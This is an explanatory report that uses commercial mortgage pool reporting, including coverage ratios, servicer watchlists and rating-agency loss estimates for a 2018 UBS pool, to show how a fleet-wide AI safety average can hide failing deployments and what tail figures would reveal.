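# Average safety scores and failing deployments: what loan-pool reporting suggests for fleets of AI systems

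## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of AI systems usually run the same system in many places at once. One company's assistant may answer billing questions for a telephone operator, summarise notes in a clinic and help pupils with homework, with different instructions and users each time. Reviewers check samples of these conversations for unsafe behaviour, and the developer can combine the results into a single published safety figure for everything it runs. Credit analysts, who judge whether borrowers will keep up their payments, have a similar problem with large groups of mortgages. They publish an average for the whole group, along with how many loans, and how much money, depend on properties that earn too little to cover the payments.

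Suppose a developer reports that 99.4% of interactions across its 200 deployments were safe last quarter, and a hospital administrator who is considering buying the system asks whether any of the 200 is unsafe. The administrator cannot tell from that figure. If every deployment handles the same number of interactions, the overall rate is 99.4% whether all 200 were safe 99.4% of the time or 198 had no unsafe interactions and the other two were unsafe in 60% of theirs. Reviewing more conversations would make the figure more precise but would not distinguish these cases, because the combined figure does not show which deployments the failures came from.

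Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes this argument about test questions. He constructs three sets of 100 questions and scores each set under two conditions. In the first set, no score changes between the conditions. In the second, 50 scores rise by 0.20 and 50 fall by 0.20. In the third, no score changes either, but ten questions have an expected loss of 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, under both conditions. The mean change is zero in all three sets, so no statistical method can tell from that mean alone which set produced it. Reynolds averages changes in scores and the developer averages the scores themselves, but in both cases many different collections of values can have the same mean. He also allows that a total can be a good answer to the developer's question, which is how the system did overall, but the administrator has a different question.

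### Terms for a fleet of AI systems

A deployment is one AI system in use in one setting, such as one customer's assistant with its own instructions, tools and users. This report counts deployments, even though a developer may have only one underlying model, because the setting changes both what the system does and how much harm its mistakes do. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, describe an assistant that receives three requests one morning. The first user wants a meeting note rewritten, the second wants a supplier's current return policy, and the third asks whether to carry out an action on a customer's account. An average accuracy figure counts an error in the note and an error with the account equally, although the first means the user rewrites a sentence by hand and the second may let an unauthorised transaction go through.

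Abbas and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop treating the model as the unit they measure. They use the "deployment policy" instead, which is the set of rules by which a system looks things up, calls a larger model, checks its draft or hands over to a person. They describe the policy's setting by the requests that arrive, the limits on computing resources, delay and the sharing of private data, the failure rates the operator will tolerate, and the human oversight available. From here on, "deployment" means one such policy operating in one such setting.

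Instructions alone can measurably change how safely a model behaves. When Anthropic tested its model Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that an operator places before a user's messages) improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A customer who builds on the same model with different instructions may well get a different safety record.

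A small invented fleet makes the remaining terms easier to follow. A developer has three deployments: a bank's help desk, a pharmacy chain's refill assistant and a tutoring company's homework helper. In one month, the help desk handles 70,000 interactions, and reviewers judge 99.8% of them safe. The refill assistant handles 25,000, of which they judge 99.0% safe, and the homework helper handles 5,000, of which they judge 90.0% safe.

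| Term | Meaning | In the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | One AI system in use in one setting | The pharmacy chain's refill assistant |
| Fleet | All the deployments a developer reports on together | The three assistants |
| Safety score | The share of a deployment's reviewed interactions that reviewers judge safe, from 0 to 100% | 90.0% for the homework helper |
| Exposure | How much use, or how many people, a deployment accounts for | 5,000 of 100,000 interactions, or 5%, for the homework helper |
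| Fleet average | The mean of the deployments' safety scores, weighted by exposure unless stated otherwise | 99.11% |
| Failing line | The safety score below which a deployment counts as failing | 98%, picked for the example |
| Watch line | A stricter score, above the failing line, that triggers review | 99.5%, so the refill assistant goes to review |
| Tail figures | The number of deployments below the failing line, their share of exposure, and how far below it they are | One deployment, 5% of exposure, 8 points below |

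To get the fleet average, the developer multiplies each safety score by that deployment's share of exposure and adds the results:

0.70 × 99.8 + 0.25 × 99.0 + 0.05 × 90.0 = 99.11

The unweighted mean, which counts each deployment equally whatever its size, is 96.27%. A headline such as "99.4% of interactions were safe" is normally a weighted mean, with each deployment weighted by its number of interactions. But if reviewers read the same number of conversations from every deployment and the developer pools the results, the figure is the unweighted mean, even though it looks like a share of all interactions. Readers therefore need to know which mean is being reported.

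We can also multiply a rate by exposure to get a number of events. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses 90% of requests for sexual content and 90% of requests for violent or extremist material. The test scores are the same, but the expected frequencies of failure differ by an order of magnitude after adjusting for how common each kind of request is. In the invented fleet, the same multiplication gives 140 unsafe interactions at the bank, 250 at the pharmacy chain and 500 at the tutoring company, so the tutoring company, with a twentieth of the use, accounts for more than half of the total.

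Counts of this kind still don't measure harm. Within one category, doubling the failure rate doubles the expected number of harmful events, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* warns that twice the failures on extremist material could do far more than twice the damage. A safety score has the same weakness because it counts a rude reply and a dangerous one equally if reviewers mark both as unsafe.

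In statistics, the "tail" is the far end of a distribution. Writers on AI safety mostly use the word for rare and very bad events. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), for instance, argues that excellent average performance can hide severe failures, and that researchers should study the tail rather than the mean where losses have a long tail. In this report, tail figures for a fleet instead describe its worst deployments. The homework helper is in the tail because it fails one time in ten, month after month, even if no single failure is catastrophic. A deployment with a very high safety score could still have one catastrophic failure, and the tail figures would miss it.

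### What a loan pool is

The borrowers in a commercial mortgage pool own offices, apartment buildings, shopping centres, hotels, warehouses and similar property. An owner borrows to buy a building or to replace an earlier loan, and the building secures the loan. According to Castro's textbook chapter *Commercial Mortgage-Backed Securities (CMBSs)*, most of these loans run for ten years at a fixed interest rate. The lender sets the regular payments as if the owner had thirty years to repay, so a large lump sum is due at the end.

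Banks and insurers traditionally kept such loans on their own books until they matured. The CRE Finance Council's *CMBS E-Primer* (2022), a handbook from the industry's trade body, traces the alternative to the US savings and loan crisis, which left property owners badly short of credit in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the newer arrangement, a lender makes the loan and immediately passes it to an investment bank or similar firm, which combines it with other loans. A trust buys the pool and issues bonds against it. Investors buy the bonds, and their money repays the original lender, which can then make new loans.

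From then on, the owners' mortgage payments go to the investors. The bonds, called commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), come in classes. Holders of the safest class generally receive their interest and principal first, and holders of the riskiest class receive theirs last.

An investor who holds such a bond has a strong interest in what each building earns. The textbook *Commercial Mortgage-Backed Securities* describes commercial mortgages as nonrecourse loans, meaning that after a default the lender can seek repayment only from the building, not from the owner's other assets. *Commercial Real Estate Lending*, an examiners' handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, notes that nonrecourse contracts usually come with a guarantee against fraud and certain other misconduct; this guarantee does not help the lender when an honest owner's building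 is unprofitable.

The debt service coverage ratio (DSCR), or coverage ratio, divides a property's income after operating costs by the loan payments due over the same period. eCFR's *Schedule AL*, the part of the US securities rules that lists the data required for each loan in a pool, sets out the exact terms. The numerator, net operating income, is revenue minus operating expenses, including property taxes, insurance, management fees, utilities and repairs. The denominator, debt service, is the total of the loan payments, including principal and interest, for the months that the property's accounts cover.

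For example, a building that collects 200 a year in rent and costs 80 to run has a net operating income of 120. Its loan payments are 100 a year.

Coverage ratio = 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2

The owner pays the lender and keeps 20. If income fell by a sixth, to 100, the ratio would be 1.0 and the income would just cover the loan payments. If income fell to 90, the ratio would be 0.9 and the owner would be 10 short. The break-even ratio is 1.0 for a building of any size, and lenders want a margin above it. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Income Property Lending* (2009), an older examiners' handbook, works through a $6.3 million mortgage with income of $694,000 and annual payments of $528,606, and describes the resulting ratio of 1.31 as good.

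eCFR lists two versions of the ratio, one based on net operating income and one based on net cash flow, which also subtracts capital costs. Suppose the building in the example needs 25 of capital spending this year. Its net cash flow is then 95, and its ratio is above 1 using net operating income but only 0.95 using net cash flow. Anyone comparing two pools has to check that both used the same version, just as anyone comparing two safety scores has to check what the reviewers counted as safe.

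A ratio below 1.0 means that the building earns less than the payments due on its loan, but the loan can still be current, usually because the owner covers the shortfall. CRE Daily's *Occupancy Is Not Saving Office Loans From DSCR Stress*, a newsletter article based on figures from the data firm Trepp, describes $12.1 billion of office loans with ratios below 1.0, none of them delinquent. The largest loans can be in this position. CRE Daily's *$10.7B in Office Loans Face Hard Maturities by 2029* gives a ratio of 0.68 for the $1.075 billion loan on 280 Park Avenue in New York in the first quarter of 2026, which means the building was earning 68 cents for each dollar due, although it was 93.5% occupied.

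### The two questions

The parts of the two cases match fairly well. A deployment corresponds to a loan, and its exposure corresponds to the loan's balance. The fleet corresponds to the pool, the safety score to the coverage ratio, and the failing line to a coverage ratio of 1.0. The last match is the loosest, because 1.0 follows from arithmetic, whereas somebody has to choose the failing line.

One question is whether a fleet's average safety score can look good while some deployments fail and, if so, how many could fail, and how badly, before the average noticeably worsened. Part of the answer is arithmetic, and the rest depends on how real deployments differ and what developers disclose about them.

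The other question is whether developers should report the average and the tail figures side by side, as credit analysts do. A yes to the first question does not settle this one, because the extra figures could mislead readers more than the average alone. A developer might review too few interactions from each deployment to tell a failing deployment from one that scored badly by chance, or it might set the threshold for failure so low that no deployment ever fell below it.

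The comparison with loans applies only to the method of reporting and does not imply that harm to a person is a kind of debt. A borrower can often make up a missed payment later, but many injuries cannot be made up for. How well the method works despite this difference needs to be tested separately.

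## How credit analysts report a pool of loans

Investors in a commercial mortgage pool can consult four kinds of report. The most detailed is a data file with an entry for every loan. A monthly table groups the loans by coverage ratio, and a watchlist contains the loans that have crossed a warning threshold. The fourth report, a rating agency's review, involves the most judgement.

The example here is UBS Commercial Mortgage Trust 2018-C9, a pool that UBS, Société Générale and other lenders put together in 2018 from about $840 million of mortgages on offices, hotels, shops and other property. By April 2026 the outstanding balance was $742.2 million and the average coverage ratio was 1.35. This is a weak pool. Borrowers were at least 90 days late on 25% of the balance, whereas the rating agency KBRA (2026) found 7.6% at least 30 days late across the US commercial mortgage securities it rates.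 Investors in a healthier pool would get the same kinds of reports.

### The file on each loan

The issuer of a publicly registered pool must file the Schedule AL data for every loan. UBS Commercial Mortgage Trust 2018-C9's *Form for Submission of Electronic Exhibits for Asset-Backed Securities* (2026), filed on 27 April, contains the data for this pool. Each loan's entry includes the interest rate, the balance and the date the borrower has paid up to. Each building's entry includes its appraised value, its occupancy, and its three largest tenants with the dates their leases end. Most building entries also include income and costs from around the time the pool began and from the latest accounts.

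The largest loan, for $65 million, is on the Aspen Lake Office Portfolio, three office buildings in Austin, Texas. Appraisers valued them at $105.2 million in January 2018 and at $47.1 million in December 2025. The two main tenants in the biggest building together rented 60% of its space, on leases ending in December 2024 and February 2025. The borrower has made payments only up to January 2025.

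In the first three months of 2025, the buildings had a net operating income of $901,799 and, after capital costs, a net cash flow of $835,021. Loan payments for those months were $859,175. The coverage ratio is therefore 1.05 on net operating income and 0.97 on net cash flow, so whether the pool's biggest loan is above or below 1.0 depends on which version the analyst uses.

Those accounts were a year old by April 2026. According to Computershare's *UBS Commercial Mortgage Trust 2018-C9* (2026), the monthly report to bondholders, the trust foreclosed on the buildings in August 2025, and its special servicer (the firm that takes over troubled loans) has been looking for new tenants since. The ratio therefore describes the buildings before the foreclosure. Computershare, the trust company that compiles the report, says it has not independently confirmed the coverage figures. Borrowers supply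 the income data, and the master servicer, which collects the payments on ordinary loans, passes on the ratios.

Few investors would read the whole file every month, because it covers more than 100 properties and a single loan can have dozens of sets of accounts.

### The monthly table by coverage band

Computershare condenses all this into a table. It sorts the loans into bands by coverage ratio, with the number of loans in each band, their combined balance and their average ratio, weighted by balance. In April 2026 no loans fell between 1.46 and 1.65, and the other bands looked like this:

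| Coverage ratio | Loans | Balance | Share of pool | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeased | 10 | $116.0 million | 15.6% | Not applicable |
| 1.35 or less | 21 | $313.7 million | 42.3% | 0.48 |
| 1.36 to 1.45 | 3 | $55.6 million | 7.5% | 1.41 |
| 1.66 to 1.75 | 1 | $4.5 million | 0.6% | 1.68 |
| 1.76 to 1.85 | 2 | $7.5 million | 1.0% | 1.78 |
| 1.86 to 2.05 | 7 | $123.5 million | 16.6% | 1.99 |
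| 2.06 to 2.30 | 2 | $46.0 million | 6.2% | 2.09 |
| 2.31 or greater | 7 | $75.3 million | 10.2% | 2.91 |
| Whole pool | 53 | $742.2 million | 100% | 1.35 |

To defease a loan, a borrower replaces the building that secures it with bonds (usually US government bonds) whose payments match those due on the loan. The building's income then no longer matters to the investor, so the table has no ratio for these loans. The pool's average of 1.35 still includes them, at a ratio of about 1.67 if we calculate backwards from the totals. That ratio probably reflects what their buildings earned before the bonds replaced them.

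Without the defeased loans the average falls to 1.29, and it describes neither half of what remains. About $313.7 million of loans average 0.48, and the other $312.4 million average 2.11:

(313.7 × 0.48 + 312.4 × 2.11) ÷ 626.1 = 1.29

With an average of 1.29, the buildings together may earn more than enough to pay everyone, but the surplus from a good building belongs to its owner, who has no duty to spend it on someone else's mortgage. In April 2026 holders of the pool's safer bond classes received their interest in full, class C holders received $22,904 of the $169,801 in interest due to them that month, and holders of the five classes below received no interest.

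Averaging makes more sense within a single loan. One loan in the pool is secured on 24 commercial properties in California and has a ratio of about 2.1. At two of the properties, an office building in Long Beach and an industrial site in Anaheim, costs exceeded income in 2025. The lender need not worry much about either, because one borrower owes the whole payment and income from all 24 properties is available to meet it. An average is a fair guide to whether a payment can be met when a surplus in one place can make up a shortfall in another, which isn't the case between separate borrowers.

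The table also divides the loans poorly. Its lowest band, "1.35 or less", groups buildings that comfortably cover their loans with ones that lose money before paying the lender anything. In the loan file, nine loans in this band, with a combined balance of $271.6 million, have ratios below 1.0, and their average is 0.37. The other four are between about 1.1 and 1.35. So 37% of the pool's balance depends on properties that earn too little to cover their payments, but an investor has to calculate that figure from the individual loans. Meanwhile, the table has five bands for ratios between 1.36 and 1.85, which together hold only six entries.

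The 21 "loans" in the lowest band are really 13, because Computershare counts notes, and lenders often split a large mortgage into several notes so that different investors or pools can each hold a part. The Midwest Hotel Portfolio, a mortgage on eight hotels in Missouri, Illinois and Indiana, consists of six notes, so Computershare lists it as six loans. The 53 entries in the whole pool represent 39 loans. The lowest band contains 40% of the pool's notes and a third of its loans. Its share of the balance is 42% either way.

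The table also mixes old ratios with new ones. Computershare reports the age of the income data separately, and those six hotel notes are the only entries with data more than two years old. Their ratio of −0.01 comes from accounts for 2023, when the hotels did not quite cover their running costs. A receiver (an outside manager who runs a property during a dispute or default) has since taken charge of all eight hotels and put them up for sale. Someone who read only the coverage table would have no reason to treat the −0.01 differently from a ratio calculated last quarter.

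### The watchlist

Each month the master servicer also prepares a watchlist, which names individual loans and explains what is wrong with them. The watchlist follows criteria from the CRE Finance Council (CREFC), a trade body, whose *Servicer Watchlist Implementation Guideline* explains how to apply them.

A fixed-rate loan goes on the list when its coverage ratio, based on net cash flow, drops below 1.10. The threshold is 1.20 for hotels and healthcare properties, probably because their income is less steady than rent from long leases. Both thresholds are deliberately set above break-even to give the servicer some time to ask questions. A building at 1.10 can lose about 9% of its net cash flow before it can't cover its loan payments, and a hotel at 1.20 can lose about 17%.

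Another rule puts a loan on the list if its ratio has fallen below 75% of what it was at underwriting, when the lender approved the loan, and is also below 1.40. Two Houston office buildings that secure one of the UBS pool's loans had a combined ratio of about 1.83 at the start and now have 1.24, or 68% of the original. That is well above 1.10, but it meets this test. The ratio for the Daimler Building in Fort Mill, South Carolina, has fallen proportionally further, from 2.30 to 1.45, but does not meet the test because it is still above 1.40.

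A loan goes on the watchlist if the borrower sends no accounts for four quarters in a row, even if there is no other reason to list it. This means a borrower cannot keep a loan off the watchlist simply by withholding the figures that would put it there. The servicer has to report the last ratio and occupancy it received, its efforts to get the missing accounts, any late payments in the past year and the result of the last inspection.

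Several criteria don't depend on coverage, including two missed payments, a fall in occupancy of more than 20% since underwriting, and a maturity date less than 90 days away. A loan also goes on the list if some of its three largest tenants, who each rent at least 5% of the space and together rent more than 30%, have leases ending within six months. Coverage is calculated from past income, while lease dates give some indication of future income. Going by the lease dates in the loan file, this rule would have put the Aspen Lake loan on the list around September 2024, several months before the borrower stopped paying.

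The servicer's written comment matters as much as the threshold. When coverage is low, CREFC asks the servicer to explain the decline, describe the local market, and report what the owner has done about costs and revenue and plans to do next. For a hotel, the comment should also give occupancy and room rates and mention any trouble with the brand it operates under.

CREFC has the servicer mark each item as "credit" or "informational" so that readers can find the serious cases first. By default, coverage below 1.10 is a credit item and missing accounts are informational. A loan with any credit item counts as credit. The servicer can change the default where circumstances justify it. In CREFC's example, five industrial buildings in New Jersey had coverage of 0.99 in the first half of 2013, down from 1.39 at underwriting, because a large new tenant had twelve months of free rent. The lender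 had initially held back $860,053 to replace that rent and was paying it out monthly. Coverage was 1.34 with that money counted as income, so the loan stays on the list as an informational item.

The criteria also define when a loan comes off the watchlist, and a borrower's promise that things will improve is not enough. If the servicer has paid a borrower's taxes or insurance, for instance, it reports each month how much the borrower still owes until the total falls below $10,000. Storm damage starts as a credit item and becomes informational only when the insurer has paid, repairs have started and the servicer has decided that the property's cash flow is not at risk. When a new tenant replaces a departing one, the servicer needs an up-to-date list of tenants and rents to support the change.

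Six of the UBS pool's loans are with the special servicer, which comments on them separately. Of the rest, four are below the coverage thresholds in the April figures. City Square and Clay Street, an office and retail complex in Oakland, has coverage of 0.78 and is only 54% occupied, down from 94% when the pool began. The Embassy Suites Indianapolis North is at 0.64, a Fairfield Inn outside Tucson is at 0.77, and a shopping centre in High Ridge, Missouri, is at 1.095. The shopping centre would not be below its threshold if the servicer rounded to two decimal places. Any fixed threshold has this weakness, but it matters little here because a loan that crosses the threshold only needs a paragraph of explanation.

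### The rating agency's review

To judge how likely each class of bonds is to be repaid, a rating agency must estimate the losses on the bad loans. In February 2025, KBRA (2025) named seven "loans of concern" in the UBS pool, which made up 33.4% of the balance, and estimated the loss on each as a percentage of the loan. For the remaining loans, it gave an average coverage ratio of 1.54. KBRA calculates this ratio from its own estimate of each property's cash flow, so the figure is not directly comparable with Computershare's.

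KBRA leaves the troubled loans out of its average and reports them separately, so readers can see that its figure of 1.54 excludes a third of the pool. In Computershare's average of 1.35, the strong loans partly offset the weak ones.

KBRA (2025) reviewed the pool again in December and named the same seven loans:

| Loan of concern | Balance, December 2025 | Estimated loss, February 2025 | Estimated loss, December 2025 |
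|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen Lake Office Portfolio, Austin | $65.0 million | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| City Square and Clay Street, Oakland | $45.0 million | 38.9% | 41.4% |
| Midwest Hotel Portfolio | $44.3 million | 26.9% | 61.4% |
| 22 West 38th Street, New York | $34.8 million | 52.7% | 71.2% |
| Radisson Oakland | $27.8 million | 58.6% | 92.8% |
| Park Place at Florham Park, New Jersey | $17.5 million | 10.4% | 10.4% |
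| The IMG Building, Cleveland | $15.5 million | 88.1% | 94.6% |

Over those ten months the loans of concern became much worse, but only KBRA's loss estimates showed it. Estimated losses on the seven loans were $141.4 million in December, compared with about $94 million if the February loss percentages are applied to the same balances. The number of loans of concern did not change, their share of the balance went from 33.4% to 33.5%, and the coverage ratio of the other loans fell from 1.54 to 1.50. An investor who tracked only those three figures would have concluded that very little had happened.

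KBRA then downgraded the bonds, cutting class B from AA to A and class D from BBB to B− in February. In September, the servicer decided that it could not expect to recover any more money it advanced on the Radisson and the 22 West 38th Street building. Servicers normally advance missed payments so that bondholders are paid on time, and when they stop, the bondholders bear the interest shortfall. KBRA (2025) warned in October that it might downgrade five classes, and in December it cut class B to BBB− and class D to CCC.

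The $141.4 million is the loss if all seven loans default. KBRA notes that it may assume a lower probability of default when it estimates the loss to the whole pool, and two of the seven borrowers, at City Square and Florham Park, were still paying. The estimates are also opinions, and they can change substantially within a year. KBRA's February figure for the Midwest hotels had more than doubled by its next review, before the end of the year.

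An analyst's judgement can be wrong, but it can also identify a troubled loan early. KBRA made Florham Park a loan of concern in November 2023 because of its coverage ratio. The loan went to the special servicer in December 2025. According to Computershare, the borrower said at that time that it could no longer cover the shortfall between the offices' income and their costs.

A list of named loans goes out of date, just as a ratio does. KBRA's list included seven of the nine loans that were below 1.0 in April 2026. The other two, the Embassy Suites and the Fairfield Inn, together owe $22.2 million. The Embassy Suites' operating income for 2025 was a third lower than the previous full-year figure, but the 2025 accounts were not complete when KBRA published its December review.

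### Limits on the worst loans in corporate loan funds

Some contracts require an average to be paired with a tail figure. A collateralised loan obligation (CLO) is a fund that buys loans to companies, usually ones with low credit ratings. Like a mortgage pool, it issues bonds against its loans in classes, but it also has a manager who can buy and sell loans, so bondholders want some control over the risks the manager takes.

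The rating agency Moody's assigns a number to every rating, with higher numbers for riskier loans. For example, B1 is 2,220, B2 is 2,720 and Caa2 is 6,500. A fund's contract commonly sets a ceiling for the weighted average of these numbers across its loans. A separate clause limits loans rated Caa1 or lower, typically to 7.5% of the fund.

Suppose the ceiling for the average is 2,800. A fund made up entirely of B2 loans has an average of 2,720 and passes. A fund with 90% in B1 loans and 10% in Caa2 loans has a lower, and so better, average of 0.9 × 2,220 + 0.1 × 6,500 = 2,648, but it exceeds the limit on the weakest loans. The manager can usually keep the excess loans, but the fund typically has to value them at market prices instead of face value when it checks whether its assets are sufficient to back its bonds. If they are not, the fund uses cash that would have gone to the investors taking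 the most risk to repay those taking the least.

### What a ratio below 1.0 predicts

All of these reports are based on the assumption that low coverage is a sign of trouble to come. In the April data for the UBS pool, borrowers were at least 90 days late on five of the nine loans with coverage below 1.0 and on none of the other 30. This supports the assumption less strongly than it appears to, because the ratios and payments are from the same date and some of the ratios fell after the borrower had already defaulted. For example, the Radisson's owner missed a payment in August 2023. The hotel lost its brand and closed in April 2025, and its latest ratio, −0.72, comes from the first nine months of that year, so that ratio cannot have caused the default.

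According to CRE Daily, Trepp reviewed $97.2 billion of office loans, so the $12.1 billion with ratios below 1.0 is about 12% of the total. Trepp looked only at performing loans, so none of these are delinquent, and the count can't show how many owners of such buildings eventually stop paying.

It is unclear how long the owners can keep paying. The median ratio among these 162 loans is 0.67, so on a typical loan the owner has to cover about a third of each payment from other funds. CRE Daily also reports that $10.7 billion of the $12.1 billion comes due by the end of 2029 and can't be extended further. An owner who can cover the monthly shortfall may still be unable to repay the whole loan or refinance it with a new lender.

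A low ratio can also be temporary. The $200 million loan on 59 Maiden Lane in Manhattan had a coverage ratio of 0.33 at the end of 2025, after five months in which one or more tenants had free rent under their leases. The free period ended in mid-December, and in the first quarter of 2026 the ratio was 2.65, with the building 97% occupied. A $90 million loan at Fairview Park Drive in Falls Church, Virginia, had a higher ratio than 0.33, at 0.63, but it had spent time with a workout specialist and has passed its original maturity date. A ranking by ratio alone would have placed 59 Maiden Lane as the worse of the two.

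Of these loans, $5.17 billion are on buildings at least 80% occupied. Servicers mention free rent for $1.46 billion of that amount, most of which is the single loan on 280 Park Avenue. Floating interest rates and high running costs are more likely problems for much of the rest, and neither ends on a known date. For most of the $5.17 billion, though, servicers give no specific cause, so investors often lack the information to tell a loan like Maiden Lane's from one like Fairview Park's.

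A better test would follow loans over time, and KBRA has done this for one part of the market. *Single-Borrower CMBS Default and Loss Study* (Kay, Bhasin and Lagerquist, 2026) examined 861 large loans, each to one borrower, that lenders turned into securities between 1993 and 2024. Defaults included loans that were at least 60 days late, went into foreclosure or needed a change of terms that meaningfully altered the payments to investors. By September 2025, 111 of the loans (12.9%) had defaulted.

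| Coverage ratio when issued | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or less | 41 | 2 | 4.9% |
| 1.2 to 2.0 | 185 | 38 | 20.5% |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | 276 | 50 | 18.1% |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 134 | 11 | 8.2% |
| Above 4.0 | 95 | 4 | 4.2% |
| Not available | 130 | 6 | 4.6% |

From 1.2 upwards, the default rate falls as coverage rises, though loans that started just below 2.0 and those just above it have similar rates. The lowest band seems to contradict the pattern, with a rate almost as low as the highest band's, but most of its loans have not had long enough to fail. Kay and colleagues point out that 29 of the 41 were less than two years old, and that 26 of those were floating-rate loans still in their initial term.

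The study uses each loan's ratio at the start, so it doesn't measure what happens to a loan whose ratio, years later, drops below 1.0. It does show how much default rates depend on the period. KBRA (2025) put the share of such loans that had ever defaulted at 1.4% in 2019, 6.4% in September 2022 and 12.9% three years later, following a pandemic, a sharp rise in interest rates and a lasting fall in demand for offices. An investor who had used the 2019 record to set a safe level of coverage would have set it too low.

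## How much failure an average can hide

Two loans are enough to show the problem. Each borrower owes 100 a year. One building earns 50 and the other earns 220, so the coverage ratio for the two together is:

(50 + 220) ÷ (100 + 100) = 1.35

This happens to be the average for the UBS pool. Together, the buildings earn 70 more than the loans require, but the first borrower is 50 short and cannot use the second borrower's surplus of 120.

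### A surplus does not pay for a shortfall

To find out how far a pool's buildings fall short, we have to work out each loan separately before adding anything up:

Total shortfall = sum over all loans of max(0, payment − income)

The expression max(0, x) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. A loan with a surplus therefore counts as zero and does not cancel another loan's shortfall. For the two loans, the total is max(0, 100 − 50) + max(0, 100 − 220) = 50 + 0 = 50.

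An analyst who has only the pool's totals can calculate the net shortfall, which is all the payments minus all the income. Here that is 200 − 270 = −70, a net surplus. The total shortfall is the sum of max(0, payment − income) over all the loans, so it counts only the loans that are short, while the net shortfall also subtracts the surpluses on the others. The total shortfall is therefore never smaller than the net shortfall, and the difference between them is the sum of the surpluses, in this case 120.

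Pool totals can understate the problem even when they look bad. If the second building earned 130, the pool would have a ratio of 0.9 and a net shortfall of 20, but the first borrower would still be 50 short.

The same sum works for a fleet if we count unsafe interactions against the number that the failing line allows. In the invented fleet of three assistants, the failing line is 98%, so a deployment may have two unsafe interactions per hundred:

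| Deployment | Unsafe interactions allowed | Unsafe interactions found | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's help desk | 1,400 | 140 | None (1,260 to spare) |
| Pharmacy chain's refill assistant | 500 | 250 | None (250 to spare) |
| Tutoring company's homework helper | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| Whole fleet | 2,000 | 890 | None (1,110 to spare) |

The fleet as a whole is well within its allowance, but the pupils had 400 more unsafe conversations than the failing line permits, and the bank's good record did not make them any safer.

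Lenders can write contracts that make one building's surplus available for another's loan. When they cross-collateralise a group of loans, each property secures every loan in the group. A cross-default clause lets the lender treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. If the two loans above had both clauses, an owner of both buildings who left the 50 unpaid could lose the profitable building too, and so would have a strong reason to pay the 50 from its surplus. We can then apply the formula to the group as if it were a single loan, and the shortfall is max(0, 200 − 270) = 0.

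This only helps if the group has a surplus to share. Morningstar, a rating agency, describes a $180.9 million asset made up of four cross-collateralised and cross-defaulted properties. The asset accounted for 9% of its pool and went to the special servicer in November 2009 because default was imminent. The trust later took ownership of the properties.

The nearest equivalent for AI systems is probably a deployment that passes its risky requests to a stronger one. If the homework helper did this, pupils would receive the stronger system's answers to those requests, so it would make sense to score the two together. Without such a link, the developer has to examine each deployment separately.

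### Coverage ratios have no ceiling

A pool's average coverage ratio puts no limit on the share of its balance below 1.0, because a ratio can be as high as a building's income allows. Suppose 90% of the balance has a ratio of 0.9 and the remaining 10% has a ratio of 5.4:

0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 5.4 = 0.81 + 0.54 = 1.35

Nine-tenths of this pool cannot cover its payments, yet its average is unchanged. The failing share could be even higher. If 99% of the balance had a ratio of 0.9, the last 1% would need a ratio of 45.9 to bring the average to 1.35. That is arithmetically possible but hard to imagine for a real building.

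In practice, the limit depends on how strong the best loans are. Fitzsimmons, Thompson and Kay (2015), in *A Closer Look at Credit Bar-Belling*, examined 101 pools that their employer, KBRA, had rated. They identified the loans that, taken individually, would deserve an investment-grade rating (one of the safer credit ratings). In 2015 these loans had an average coverage ratio of 4.37, compared with 1.76 for all loans. If 87% of a pool's balance has a ratio of 0.9, loans at 4.37 making up the other 13% are enough to raise the pool's average to 1.35.

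The real effect on coverage was much smaller, because the investment-grade loans made up only 4.1% of that year's lending. Removing them would lower the average from 1.76 to about 1.65. An investor would want to know about that difference, but it would not turn a healthy pool into a failing one.

### Safety scores stop at 100%

No deployment can score above 100%, so strong deployments can offset only a limited amount of failure elsewhere. If a fleet has 100,000 interactions and an average score of 98%, 2,000 of those interactions are unsafe. At a score of 90%, it takes 20,000 interactions to produce 2,000 unsafe ones, so deployments that score 90% or less can account for at most 20% of the fleet's interactions. Deployments that score 50% or less can account for at most 4,000 interactions, or 4%.

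For the general rule, let m be the fleet average and t the score we are interested in, both as fractions, and let F be the share of exposure in deployments that score t or less.

1. The average unsafe rate across the fleet is 1 − m.
2. Deployments that score t or less have an unsafe rate of at least 1 − t, so they contribute at least F × (1 − t) to that average.
3. The other deployments contribute zero or more, because nobody can have a negative number of unsafe interactions.
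4. Therefore F × (1 − t) ≤ 1 − m, and dividing both sides by 1 − t gives:

F ≤ (1 − m) ÷ (1 − t)

This is a case of Markov's inequality, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. The table gives the largest possible share of exposure at or below each score:

| Fleet average | 98% or less | 90% or less | 50% or less | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100% | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| 99% | 50% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
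| 99.4% | 30% | 6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A high average therefore rules out widespread severe failure but still allows a lot of moderate failure. It puts the weakest limit on how common scores just below the average can be. If the average is 99% and the failing line is 98%, nearly half the fleet's use could be in failing deployments.

The hospital administrator who heard that 99.4% of interactions were safe can get a partial answer. If the 200 deployments are equally busy, at most 12 of them (6%) can score 90% or less. At most two can score 40% or less, since 0.006 ÷ 0.60 is 1%. The fleet with two deployments unsafe in 60% of their interactions was therefore an extreme case, because every other deployment had to be perfect.

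Real deployments are rarely perfect, and a reader who knows the best score in the fleet can calculate a tighter limit. If no deployment scores above g, the average can be at most F × t + (1 − F) × g, which rearranges to:

F ≤ (g − m) ÷ (g − t)

If the average is 98% and the best score is 99%, at most 1 ÷ 9 of exposure, or about 11%, can be at 90% or below. The limit is 20% if the best score is unknown. Publishing the best score with the average can therefore show readers that less exposure has low scores than the average alone would allow.

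All these limits assume that the scores are exact, and sampling error loosens them.

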